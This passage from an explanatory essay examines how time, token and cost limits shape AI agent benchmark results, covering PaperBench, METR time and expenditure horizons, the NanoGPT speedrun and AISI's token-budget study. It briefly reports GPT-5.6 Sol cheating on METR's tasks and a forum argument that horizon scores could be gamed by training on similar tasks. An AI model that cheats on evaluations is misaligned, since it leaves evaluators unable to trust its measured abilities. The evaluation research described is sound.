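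The benefit of more attempts shrinks as the budget grows. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of four attempts averages 1.03 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 16 averages 1.77, so going from two hours to eight gains more than going from eight to 32. Since every attempt stops after two hours, no number of attempts will produce a solution that takes six hours to build. A person working through the whole budget can keep using what they learned in earlier hours.

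When an agent makes several attempts, someone also has to pick the best one. On most RE-Bench problems, the agent can do this itself because it can check its own score. A PaperBench agent never sees the rubric, so if evaluators graded several of its attempts and reported only the best, they would be making a choice the agent couldn't have made.

### PaperBench's human baseline

The eight people who filled in timesheets for PaperBench worked on four of its 20 papers. Starace and colleagues matched participants with the papers they felt most confident about and collected three independent attempts at each paper. After a week, the researchers graded the work and let only the best attempt at each paper continue, for up to three more weeks.

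The agent, o1, ran for 36 hours in a scaffold that didn't let it stop early. Its files were saved every hour, and the versions from hours 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36 were graded. Each score is the average of three runs. The human experts' timesheets made it possible to grade their work at various points too.

At first o1 was well ahead, but its score mostly levelled off after the first hour, while the people's scores rose slowly for several hours and kept rising. After 24 hours the people were ahead. The human attempt at one paper ended then, so the final comparison covers three papers. On those, the best human attempts reached 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1.

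The scores on all 20 papers show the same levelling off. With this scaffold, o1 averaged 24.4% in 12 hours and 26.0% in 36. The gain of 1.6 points is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real, but the runs took three times as long. If model fees grew in proportion, the longer runs also cost an extra $800 per paper.

Starace and colleagues suggest that o1 writes a lot of code quickly and then fails to work out how to improve it, while people spend their first hours digesting the paper. That seems plausible, but the participants knew they had at least a week, so they had no reason to have anything ready to grade after an hour. With a one-hour deadline, they would probably have skimmed the paper and started writing code. The early scores therefore don't show what people could have done under a short limit, and o1's early lead might be smaller if they had worked under one.

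### Which conditions helped whom

The rule about attempts probably helped the human experts most, because their score is the best of three attempts, while o1's is the average of three. If human scores on the same paper had a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of three would typically be 8.5 points above an average attempt, which is more than half of the 15-point gap. With a standard deviation of about 17 points, selection could explain the whole gap. The 48 hours also exclude the time other participants spent on attempts that were not continued.

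There is a case for selecting the best human attempt, because Starace and colleagues wanted an "expert" score, and someone who chose the wrong paper or had a bad week isn't a good standard for expertise. But a fair comparison would then use o1's best attempt out of three.

Participants could also use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so the baseline compares people who had access to AI with an agent working alone. If the assistants helped, people without them would have scored lower. But the assistants may not have helped, since METR cites a 2025 study by Becker and colleagues as evidence that people can do worse with AI than without it. Anyone deciding whether an agent can replace a researcher probably wants a comparison with researchers as they actually work, and by 2025 they often used AI assistants.

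The time comparison is harder to judge because the logged hours could mislead in either direction. Overnight experiments counted as work, so 48 logged hours may contain far fewer hours of thought, which makes people look slower than they were. But they also did unlogged thinking between sessions, which makes them look faster. In addition, the people's final score is from hour 48, while o1 had at most 36 hours. o1 gained so little between hours 12 and 36 that another 12 hours would hardly have changed the result.

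In four attempts, participants had an A100 GPU because no A10 was available. The A100 is faster than the A10 that o1 had, which may have let participants test their code sooner. Starace and colleagues expect the effect on scores to be insignificant, since every submission still had to produce its results on an A10 in the reproduction run.

Grading errors may have made the human experts' lead look smaller than it was. Under the hypothetical strict judge described earlier, measured scores of 41.4% for the experts and 26.6% for the agents would correspond to true scores of about 50% and 31%. The gap would then be 19 points instead of 15.

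The small sample makes everything else less certain, though it doesn't favour either side. It has only 12 attempts, and the final figure depends on the best attempts on three papers. With three different papers, the human experts' lead could easily have been 5 points or 25.

On balance, the conditions seem to have favoured the people, so the size of their lead isn't very reliable. The shapes of the curves are more convincing, because picking the best of three people would raise the human curve but can't explain why o1's curve went nearly flat after an hour.

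### Equal hours and equal money

o1's model fees came to about $33 an hour, and Starace and colleagues assumed $100 an hour for expert graders. If human participants were paid the graders' rate, 24 hours of work would cost $2,400 for a participant and about $800 for o1. o1 earned most of its score in the first hour.

If the two had equal money instead of equal time, o1 could work for 72 hours on the person's $2,400. Assuming its score stayed level, the person would still catch up at roughly that point. But a laboratory that needed only o1's level of quality would waste money by paying a person for it.

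METR calls such a break-even point the expenditure horizon, meaning the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget and the person above it. In a second note published three days later, METR (2026) argued that money is a more natural scale than time for comparing agents with people. Money is also what a laboratory has to divide between salaries, model fees and computers.

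If people need c dollars for each 1% of improvement, and an agent achieves a(x) percent after spending x dollars, the horizon is the point where

a(x) = x / c

To find it, evaluators need the agent's full curve of score against time and need to know how long humans take to make progress. METR notes that most benchmarks of this kind report no human baseline, or only one for a single length of time, such as 8 or 40 hours. Using a single threshold also loses information, as any pass mark does.

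### The NanoGPT speedrun

METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Contributors set 82 records, cutting the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes in 2026. The contest is a demanding test because people had already found the easy improvements.

To estimate c, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. Together, the six records took about 140 hours and saved 9.8% of the training time, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. METR then used a language model to estimate the hours behind the other records from their code and discussions. The model's estimates for the six known records were too low, so METR scaled its estimates up by 58%. This gave around 16 hours for each 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

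The agents started from record 78, set in March 2026, with a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each could use 32 H100 GPUs and spend up to about $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains turned out to be noise when METR reran their final versions, so both had an expenditure horizon of $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest.

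These amounts depend heavily on what human progress costs. METR recalculated two of the horizons under other assumptions, and dividing each horizon by the assumed cost gives the improvement at which agent and human were level:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: gain | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
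| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

METR argues that the gain should be less sensitive to the assumption than the horizon is. This is true between the second and third rows, where the horizons roughly quadruple and the gains hardly change, but not between the first and second. If people are cheap, they overtake Opus 4.8 almost immediately, and the two models switch order. The $14,400 is also more than METR planned to spend on any run, so it depends on what the agent would have done with more money.

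The true human cost could well be higher than $2,500. METR didn't count the 500 or so hours that one contributor spent over the year thinking and chatting about ideas. Spread over his 18 records, that adds about 28 hours to each, compared with an average of 24 hours for the six records in the interviews. Counting all 500 hours would more than double the cost of his records and lengthen the agents' horizons.

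METR also left out the contributors' spending on GPUs, but this matters less. The two each spent $3,000 to $4,000 across all their records, or around $300 a record, compared with $3,600 for 24 hours of labour. For the agents, by contrast, experiments made up 70–90% of the total cost in most runs. METR attributes this to its own scaffold, which gave agents constant access to all the GPUs, and expects a better one to cost less but not to find much larger improvements.

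The quality of the improvements suggests that the agents' horizons are shorter than the table shows, because the table gives full credit for changes that the speedrun's maintainer would have rejected. He judged that he could accept changes accounting for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He called one of GPT-5.5's changes, a faster way of loading data, the "coolest one". He would have rejected others as brittle, including one that kept training past the end of the schedule until the model reached the target.

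### Why not run the agent again?

If an agent with an expenditure horizon of $3,300 beats people at small budgets, a laboratory might be able to run it ten times at $1,000 each and collect ten sets of gains.

METR answers with a comparison to apple picking. An agent fills a basket quickly but can reach only the low branches, while a person with a ladder starts more slowly but can keep picking. Sending the agent back to the same tree doesn't help, because it has already picked the apples it can reach. On this account, an agent's prospects depend on how much work other agents have already done, but not on how much people have done. Record 78 already included at least one improvement made by an AI, so some of the improvements within the six agents' reach may already have been made.

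The model also explains why repeated attempts help on some tasks more than others. Another attempt may succeed if the first failed through bad luck, but it will stop at about the same point if the first stopped because the agent could not come up with the remaining ideas.

NanoGPT is only one case, however. In an earlier note on the speedrun, METR (2026) warned that relevant ideas may be in a model's training data, that the records include only the ideas that worked, and that training a model with 124 million parameters may be very different from training one with over 100 billion. The speedrun also has an exact measure of success, and an expenditure horizon can't be calculated for research without one.

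An agent's curve may eventually stay above the human curve at every budget, in which case the expenditure horizon would no longer exist. METR says that if this held across all of frontier AI development, it would meet many definitions of automated AI research.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's better-known measure, the time horizon, doesn't give agents and people equal time or equal money. People's times only set the length of each task, which an agent then attempts six times. In a common form of the curve that METR fits to the results, the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is

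P = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^β)

H is the 50% time horizon, since P is one half when t equals H. The number β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR also reports an 80% horizon, the length at which the agent should succeed four times out of five. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data file as of October 2026:

| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
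| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon. Its curve is flatter, with a β of about 0.6 compared with nearly 1 for Gemini. If both curves have the form above, Gemini is more likely to succeed on tasks shorter than about two and a quarter hours, and Opus on longer ones. The intervals overlap so much that neither lead is certain, but the reversal is a good reason to compare models on more than one horizon.

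The task lengths are uncertain too. METR averages only successful attempts, so a task that most people fail can look shorter than it is, and an agent that solves it gets too little credit. But METR's contractors start each task with little background, which lengthens the estimates. A 2-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in that time, and someone who already knew the project might need much less.

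### Why METR called long horizons unreliable

In May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks. METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than the point where success falls to 50% to locate that point. Its February 2026 progress report (METR (2026)) acknowledges that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. In the larger set that METR (2026) introduced in January, 31 of the 228 tasks are eight hours or longer, up from 14 in the earlier set. That still leaves few tasks longer than 16 hours for finding where an agent starts to fail.

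The forum post *How to game the METR plot* makes a similar criticism of an earlier stage of the chart. It counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a horizon significantly. If an agent succeeds on 8 of the 14 tasks instead of 7, its odds of success rise by a third. With β at 0.8, and if those tasks alone determined the curve's position, the horizon would grow by about 43%. Two extra successes would double it. The real effect is smaller because METR fits the curve to all its tasks, but it helps explain why the intervals are so wide.

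The post also argues that companies train their models on the same kinds of task that fall in that range, such as security puzzles and machine-learning exercises. A company could then lengthen its model's horizon without making the model better at anything else. The post doesn't claim that any company does this on purpose. If the argument is right, the horizon measures something real, but METR's tasks are a poor sample of research.

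Cheating also makes the estimates uncertain, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol, and so do choices in the calculation. METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026.

### Whether horizons measure lavish spending

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI trends, asks how the cost of using agents changes as they take on longer tasks. If agents could do tasks three times as long each year, and the cost per task also tripled, they would stay just as competitive with people on price. If costs grew faster than that, a rising time horizon would partly reflect companies' willingness to spend more. METR's chart doesn't distinguish between these cases because time horizons don't measure cost.

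Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks the cost of running agents has risen only because the tasks are longer. It calculates that current agents complete tasks at their 50% horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time, for roughly 3% of what it would cost to pay a person, and that this share hasn't increased.

That is a strong reply for tasks that consist mostly of writing code, but it covers only the fees for running the model. In METR's speedrun, these fees were 10–30% of the cost of most runs. If the same share applied to an agent whose fees were 3% of the human wage, its total cost would be 10–30% of that wage. People also need to run experiments, but the speedrun's human contributors used far fewer GPUs.

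### Horizons and real research work

The more serious dispute is over what a long horizon implies about ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's tasks are too neat, because a program must be able to mark each one a success or failure. He compares them with AI companies' reports on their own staff's work and finds that agents manage much shorter tasks there.

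Part of his evidence comes from OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success on its own research tasks rose between March and October:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A METR-style curve fitted to the midpoint of each range gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. This calculation is crude, with only two points per curve, but the horizons are far below METR's. Their growth rate is closer to METR's, doubling about every five months.

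Naam's main finding is that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart predict. The same crude curves also show slow growth, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October, although both values lie well outside the range of the data. Agents seem to have become much better at sometimes finishing long tasks, but not much more reliable on short ones.

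In its published answers to common questions, METR warns that an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean an agent can do eight hours of an experienced professional's work. It adds that horizons differ greatly between fields and that agents do worse on messier tasks. Agents also do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test scores it. METR's *Notes* list a study in which project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes that passed a benchmark's tests.

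The OpenAI figures are evidence against reading a horizon in hours as the length of job an agent can take over, and against forecasts built on that reading. They don't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. The kind of work matters as much as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

METR has since extended its tests to longer and messier tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. A working week is well past the old 16-hour mark. But Newsroom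 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the human times for the added tasks as estimates, and an error in those estimates would cause an error in the time horizon.

The new tests also include work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

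## What happens to scores when the limit is changed

In 2025, *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* limited most of its Code-Dev runs to an hour because earlier agents had gained little after that. Its two models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, date from about the same time as the models whose scores had levelled off, so the limit was a reasonable way to save money. But anyone who uses the same limit for a 2026 agent assumes that scores levelled off because of the task and not because of the models of early 2025.

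The evidence suggests that scores level off because of the agents. Human experts kept improving on the same papers long after o1's score had gone nearly flat, so there was still plenty of credit to earn. In the one-hour runs, letting agents look up working code snippets from related papers raised o3-mini's average on five papers from 24.6% to 31.9%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 27.0% to 35.2%. In a third scaffold, PaperCoder, which didn't have the one-hour limit, o3-mini scored 42.3% without any snippets. All of these scores are the best of three attempts. Even o3-mini could therefore earn more than 24.6% on these papers.

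The snippets might also have helped the agents make use of a second hour, but the limit ended the runs before any such benefit could appear. Running a 2026 agent on the same papers with limits of one hour and 12 hours would test this directly. Several groups have compared time limits this way on other research tasks.

### AutoDataBench with four times as long

Luo and colleagues added a longer time limit to AutoDataBench because they couldn't tell whether the low scores were due to the agents' abilities or the 45-minute limit.

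The agent starts with an existing task and the records of six attempts at it by DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model that the new training data should improve. It must write one new task for the same collection, including instructions, a working environment and a program that checks the answer. One original task required a Slack message about a customer's complaint. DeepSeek V4 Pro got it right all six times, so it had little left to learn from that task. Kimi K3 wrote a new task in which the message must list every critical incident that is still open, which means comparing earlier and later emails. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved the new task in two of six attempts.

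The score multiplies three numbers:

score = gate × difficulty × quality

The gate is 1 unless the new task has any of eight defects, such as a checking program that accepts wrong answers or a text that only changes the names in the original, in which case it is 0. Difficulty is 1 if DeepSeek V4 Pro solves the new task in one to four of six attempts, and 0 otherwise.

Quality comes from a hidden rubric. Claude Opus 5 reads the records of the original task and lists about five of DeepSeek V4 Pro's habits, mostly ones that caused failures. One such habit is to settle a conflict between two sources by their dates, without reading whether one replaces the other. A judge then checks how many of these habits the new task brought into play. If the rubric has N usable items and the new task covers m of them,

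quality = min(1, m / ⌈0.6N⌉)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, so three items out of five earn full marks. In PaperBench, passing some rubric items always earns some credit. Here a task that covers the whole rubric still scores 0 if it is too easy.

Kimi K3 scored 0.184 with a 45-minute limit, the highest of the five agents, and 0.541 with 180 minutes. At 45 minutes, only 21% of its tasks had the right difficulty, but those that also passed the gate covered the rubric almost fully.

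| Task collection | Score at 45 minutes | Score at 180 minutes | Estimate for the best of four 45-minute attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench (office work) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific computing) | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Terminal-Bench (software and command-line work) | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| All three | 0.184 | 0.541 | 0.51 |

The order of the collections changed with the time limit. Kimi K3 did best on office work when it had 45 minutes and on scientific computing when it had 180. A company using the short runs to decide where to use the agent would have made a different choice after seeing the long runs.

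Luo and colleagues think the agent used the extra time to test how hard its drafts were and adjust them. Their cost figures imply that the number of usable tasks rose from 9 to about 29 in 48 attempts. But the 180-minute runs also used the model's highest reasoning setting, while the 45-minute runs used its default. They therefore claim only that more time helps, not that it triples the score.

The last column of the table estimates roughly what the agent could have done with the same time split into four independent attempts, using the 45-minute score as the chance of success in each. Overall, four short attempts would do about as well as one long one. On Terminal-Bench, though, the long attempt did twice as well as the estimate, which suggests that some of the work there takes longer than 45 minutes. These are small numbers (a score of 0.06 means about one usable task in 16), and the estimates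 are too high if Kimi K3 kept succeeding on the same few easy originals.

### Noisy gains in TML-bench

Pinchuk found a less regular effect with his three limits. He tested ten models on four competitions, giving 40 curves of result against time. As the limit rose, the median result never got worse in 23 of them, but it got worse at some point in the other 17. If time made no difference and the three medians fell in random order, only about one curve in six, or roughly seven of the 40, would never get worse. So the longer runs probably did better on the whole, although the agents' instructions changed along with the limit.

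Some of the gains were tiny. In a competition to forecast foot traffic in shops, MiniMax-M2.1 had the lowest error at every limit. Its error fell by 1.6% when the limit went from 240 to 600 seconds, and by another 0.4% at 1,200 seconds. Differences that small can easily be due to chance. In the same competition, the middle half of GLM 4.7 Flash's runs at 1,200 seconds had errors from 0.070 to 0.222.

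Pinchuk also reports that average performance rises with the limit, but this is weaker evidence than the count of curves. At each limit, he scores the best model as 1 and the worst as 0. If every model halved its error, the average on this scale would stay the same. The average can rise just because the weaker models have moved closer to the best one.

### When the agent knows the deadline

Evaluators can plot scores against time with less compute by running the agent once for a long time and scoring its work at several points, instead of running it separately under each limit. Starace and colleagues did this with o1's 36-hour runs. However, an agent's score one hour into a 36-hour run may differ from the score it would have achieved with a one-hour limit.

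Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, built an agent called Malena, which works on an MLE-bench competition in one continuous session with very few tools. In one experiment, they ran a bare version of it with DeepSeek V4 Pro (Preview) under several time limits. The prompts were almost identical apart from the limit and the reminders of how much time was left. At the same elapsed time, results varied considerably with the total time the agent expected to have. Brilliantov and colleagues infer that the agent adapts how long it explores new ideas before it refines the best one.

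An agent that expects 12 hours might spend four hours on quick tests of different ideas and the next eight training the best one. A snapshot at hour four would contain nothing worth submitting. With a four-hour limit, the same agent might train its first reasonable idea and submit a decent model, so the snapshot would understate its four-hour score. The snapshot could also overstate that score if the tighter deadline made the agent rush and skip its checks.

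The experiment covers only one model, and it scores each run by the submission that did best on the hidden test data, though the agent couldn't have known which submission that was. But other runs from the same work also suggest that an agent's behaviour depends on how close the deadline is. In 24-hour runs with another model, GLM 5.2, the agent AiScientist generally lagged behind three others until the last four hours, then quickly caught up. Scoring these runs at hour 20 would have made AiScientist look much weaker than it was at the end.

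If an agent never learns the time limit, it can't plan around it, so snapshots from a long run should match separate short runs except for chance. The early PaperBench agents knew the limit but didn't seem to plan around it, so o1's snapshots may be close to its results under shorter limits. This assumption is riskier for newer agents.

### One long session or several attempts

Brilliantov and colleagues varied the time limit on a single attempt up to 12 hours and found that longer attempts scored better. They then compared sets of attempts that together took about six hours, keeping the attempt from each set that looked best. In this comparison, allowing more than three hours per attempt improved scores little. Many attempts ended well before their limit, even when the prompt encouraged the agent to use the time.

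Over 24 hours, they compared Malena's single session with a series of independent attempts of up to six hours each. Both used GLM 5.2. The results are the average percentage of human competitors that the agent beat:

| | One 24-hour session | Independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Best submission on the hidden test | 71.2% | 71.0% |
| Submission with the best score in the agent's own checks | 69.3% | 64.2% |

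The single session and the independent attempts produced equally good best submissions. The single session did better only when the agent had to choose a submission using its own checks. Brilliantov and colleagues hypothesize that an agent in one session can compare its models fairly because it tests them all on the same held-out data. In independent attempts, the agent chooses the test data separately each time, so a high score may just mean an easy test. The independent attempts also started strongly and slowed down later, so they would have compared better at a shorter time limit.

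### Separate runs at each limit

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng et al., 2026) tests whether agents benefit from remembering earlier tasks. Five agents worked through series of related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. In one version, the agent kept its conversation and files from one problem to the next, and in the other it started afresh every time.

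The lead of the agents with a memory depended on when they were scored. They led by an average of 24.0 points out of 100 a quarter of the way through a problem, but by 1.2 points at the deadline, when only two of the five were still ahead. Their main advantage was reaching a working solution sooner.

To capture this in one number, Qin and colleagues average the best score so far over the whole time limit B:

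U = (1/B) × ∫₀ᴮ (best score by time t) dt

The score is averaged over the time limit, counting as zero until the first valid solution. Suppose two agents work on a 30-minute problem and each finds a single valid solution worth 0.8, one after six minutes and the other after 24. The first averages 0.64 and the second 0.16. Averaging rewards speed, which a final score doesn't measure. The average still depends on the limit, because the first agent would get 0.72 if the problem lasted an hour and it made no further progress.

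Qin and colleagues also ran one agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a series of five related problems, in separate runs with limits of 15, 30 and 60 minutes. As the limit grew, memory made less difference to the final results but more difference to the first solution. They attribute this to an agent without a memory having time to catch up, while an agent with one brings more experience from the earlier problems, which also ran longer.

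Snapshots could not have isolated this effect, because by minute 15 of a 60-minute problem, the agent with a memory has already spent an hour on each earlier problem. Under a real 15-minute limit, it would have spent only 15 minutes on each. The finding comes from one agent and one series with three repetitions, so it needs to be checked with other agents and series.

### More tokens

The broadest comparison of limits varies tokens rather than hours. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with increasing token budgets. AISI also let models submit more than once and shortened the record of earlier work when it grew too long, so the score gains don't come purely from longer attempts.

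The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives these results:

| Kind of task | Token budget | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (TerminalBench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro) | from 1 million to 10 million | success rates up by about 25% |
| Mathematics and academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | up to 5 million | a gain of about 22% |
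| Cybersecurity | above 10 million | about 8% of tasks solved only at this level |
| Medicine (HealthBench) | within the standard budget | no further gain for any model |

The percentages could be relative increases or percentage points. A 25% rise from a success rate of 40% would give 50% if the increase is relative, or 65% if it is in percentage points.

AISI explains the uneven gains by arguing that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and help little when feedback is missing or slow, as it may be for medical advice. Kimi K3's results on AutoDataBench fit this explanation, since the model could test its drafts on DeepSeek V4 Pro. PaperBench agents can't see the rubric, but they can run their code and compare the output with the numbers in the paper. A 2026 agent might therefore keep improving on PaperBench for much longer than o1 did,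 although AISI's results don't test this directly.

Most of these are not research tasks. An exam question has a known answer, and fixing a bug in existing software is much narrower than replicating a paper. More tokens also don't make a training run finish sooner.

Newer models gained more from a larger budget than older ones. The Decoder reports that the longest time horizon of any model rose from about two hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Measured progress was also faster with the larger budget, with the horizon doubling every 40 to 50 days instead of every 67 to 91. A fixed small budget can therefore understate the difference between generations. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks.

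The AISI researchers also compared token use with the time human experts need, across 211 software tasks from METR and 78 cybersecurity tasks of their own. They found a power law, which means that multiplying the human time by a given factor always multiplies the tokens by a fixed factor too:

tokens = a × (human time)^b

An agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. A working week is about 40 hours, so the thousandfold increase from an hour to a week would put the exponent b at nearly 1.9, and doubling the length of a task would more than triple the tokens needed. The figures are only orders of magnitude, so the true exponent could be quite different. But if b is well above 1, a token budget that is generous for one-hour tasks soon becomes too small as tasks get longer.

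### What a failure at the deadline shows

If a factory tests light bulbs for 1,000 hours and some are still burning at the end, it knows only that those bulbs last more than 1,000 hours. Statisticians call such observations censored.

If a 12-hour limit stops an agent that is still working, success would have taken more than 12 hours, if it had come at all. Recording the attempt as a failure is fair for a 12-hour limit, but it doesn't show what the agent could do in 13 hours or a month.

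A second limit can help. Let c be the share of tasks that an agent would finish eventually, and suppose that each of those has the same chance of being finished in any hour until it is done. The share finished by hour L is

S(L) = c × (1 − e^(−λL))

where λ sets the pace. A score of 30% at 12 hours fits many values of c, but a score at 24 hours narrows them down:

| Score at 12 hours | Score at 24 hours | Share finished eventually (c) |
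|---|---|---|
| 30% | 33% | 33% |
| 30% | 45% | 60% |
| 30% | 51% | 100% |

The first agent has almost reached its limit, while the third is just slow. Real agents won't follow the formula exactly. If some tasks take an agent much longer than others, it finishes the quick ones first and the rest more slowly than the formula predicts, so the estimate of c would be too low. The formula also assumes that the deadline doesn't affect how the agent works. This is reasonable for light bulbs, but Malena knew when the test would end and may have worked differently because of it.

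If an agent submits a wrong answer and stops before the time limit, its failure is not censored. Most agents on ReplicationBench stopped before reaching either of their limits, so a longer limit alone would have changed little for them. A scaffold like Malena's, which prompts the agent to continue whenever it stops early, might have made more difference.

Some failed rubric items in a PaperBench submission may describe code that the agent wrote badly, and others may describe experiments that it never reached. Only the second kind is censored by the time limit, but both count as zero in the Replication Score. An evaluator could tell them apart by checking the logs to see what the agent was doing when time ran out.

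*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* warns that a score curve can level off because of a timeout or a cap on the number of turns, such as the 100-message cap in Inspect Evals. Splitting the token budget can also end an attempt too soon. AISI points out that a model can spend the same tokens on one long attempt or several shorter ones, and that stopping early may prevent the step, or the fresh attempt, that would have solved the task.

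### Publishing a curve or a single score

AISI now tests leading models at several compute budgets, and treats a result as informative only when additional compute no longer extends what the model can do. This suits a safety evaluation, because a low score on a small budget could give false reassurance about what someone might achieve by spending heavily.

If an agent is run separately at several time limits, each double the one before, all the runs together take less than twice as long as the longest. For o1 on PaperBench, separate runs of 1.5, 3, 6 and 12 hours would cost about $750 per paper in model fees, compared with $400 for the 12-hour run alone. Grading four submissions instead of one would add about $200.

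It is harder to choose between testing more time limits and repeating runs more often at each limit. Brilliantov and colleagues note that three 24-hour runs on all 75 MLE-bench tasks already take thousands of GPU hours, and that published results rarely use more than three runs per task. A curve with only one run at each time limit could be mostly noise, and some of the TML-bench curves seem to be mostly noise even with five.

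A score at a single limit is enough for many purposes. A laboratory that can spend $10 on each task needs to know what an agent can do for $10, and a success that costs $10,000 is no use to it. A higher score at a longer limit also may not mean better value for money. Kimi K3's score on AutoDataBench nearly tripled with the longer limit, but the cost of a usable task rose from $11.88 to $12.62, according to Luo and colleagues. A company buying thousands of training tasks would have no reason to prefer the longer runs.

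The forum post *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* recommends looking at budget and time horizon together to tell whether costs are rising only because agents do larger tasks. In AISI's results, a budget 20 times as large lengthened the best time horizon sevenfold, so the budget per hour of human work nearly tripled. Budgets are upper limits, and the agents may have used less. But if costs rose in proportion to the budgets, the longer horizon came partly from spending more on each hour of human work.

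The Decoder notes that tokens could become cheaper, which would let more people afford budgets that are expensive today. A score measured at a fixed price would then be out of date even if the model hadn't changed. If the report instead gave a curve of scores across token budgets, readers could look up the score for the larger budget the same money would buy, provided the evaluators had tested budgets that large.

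## What runs of several days show that short runs do not

A longer time limit helps only if the agent uses the extra time, and many agents stop before time runs out. Some recent runs have lasted days or weeks, which is long enough to see what an agent does with time to spare and whether it can abandon an idea that isn't working.

### Agents that stop early

PaperBench's standard scaffold lets an agent end its attempt whenever it chooses, and most of the models that Starace and colleagues tested often did so before their twelve hours were up. The researchers also built a second scaffold, IterativeAgent, which removes the option to stop and prompts the model to work one step at a time. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle to match human researchers in paper replication test* gives the average scores with each:

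| Model | Standard scaffold | IterativeAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |

Changing the scaffold reversed the order of the two best models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led o1 by 7.8 points in the standard scaffold and trailed it by 8.3 points in IterativeAgent, so each score reflects both the model and the scaffold. Comparing each model in its better scaffold would put o1 ahead by 3.4 points, but this is fair only if the evaluator works equally hard to find a good scaffold for every model.

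o1's score in IterativeAgent mostly levelled off after the first hour, so the remaining eleven hours can't explain much of its improvement. IterativeAgent also changed two things at once. Perhaps o1 had been stopping within the first hour, or perhaps it wrote better code in small steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have had little to gain because it was already using its time, and the new prompts may have disrupted an approach that worked well. Testing a third scaffold with only one of the two changes would help to separate these explanations.

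Newer agents stop early too. In PostTrainBench, an agent has a fixed time to train a small language model to do better on question-answering tests. According to a leaderboard note that Kirgis and colleagues quote, someone manually prompted GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped with time left. Kampa and colleagues, whose longest time limit is two hours, also found that agents differ in how they manage time.

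Whether to prompt an agent to continue depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A laboratory that leaves an agent alone overnight needs to know what it does without prompting. A safety evaluator should usually prompt it, since anyone who wanted to misuse the agent could do the same with one line of text. Scores from the two methods aren't comparable, so the note on the PostTrainBench leaderboard is useful.

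### Six days on an open question

Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 six days for each of two research questions, six times the limit in MLE-bench. In their method, which they call a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the same question as an unpublished paper, and the researchers who wrote the paper review the agent's work.

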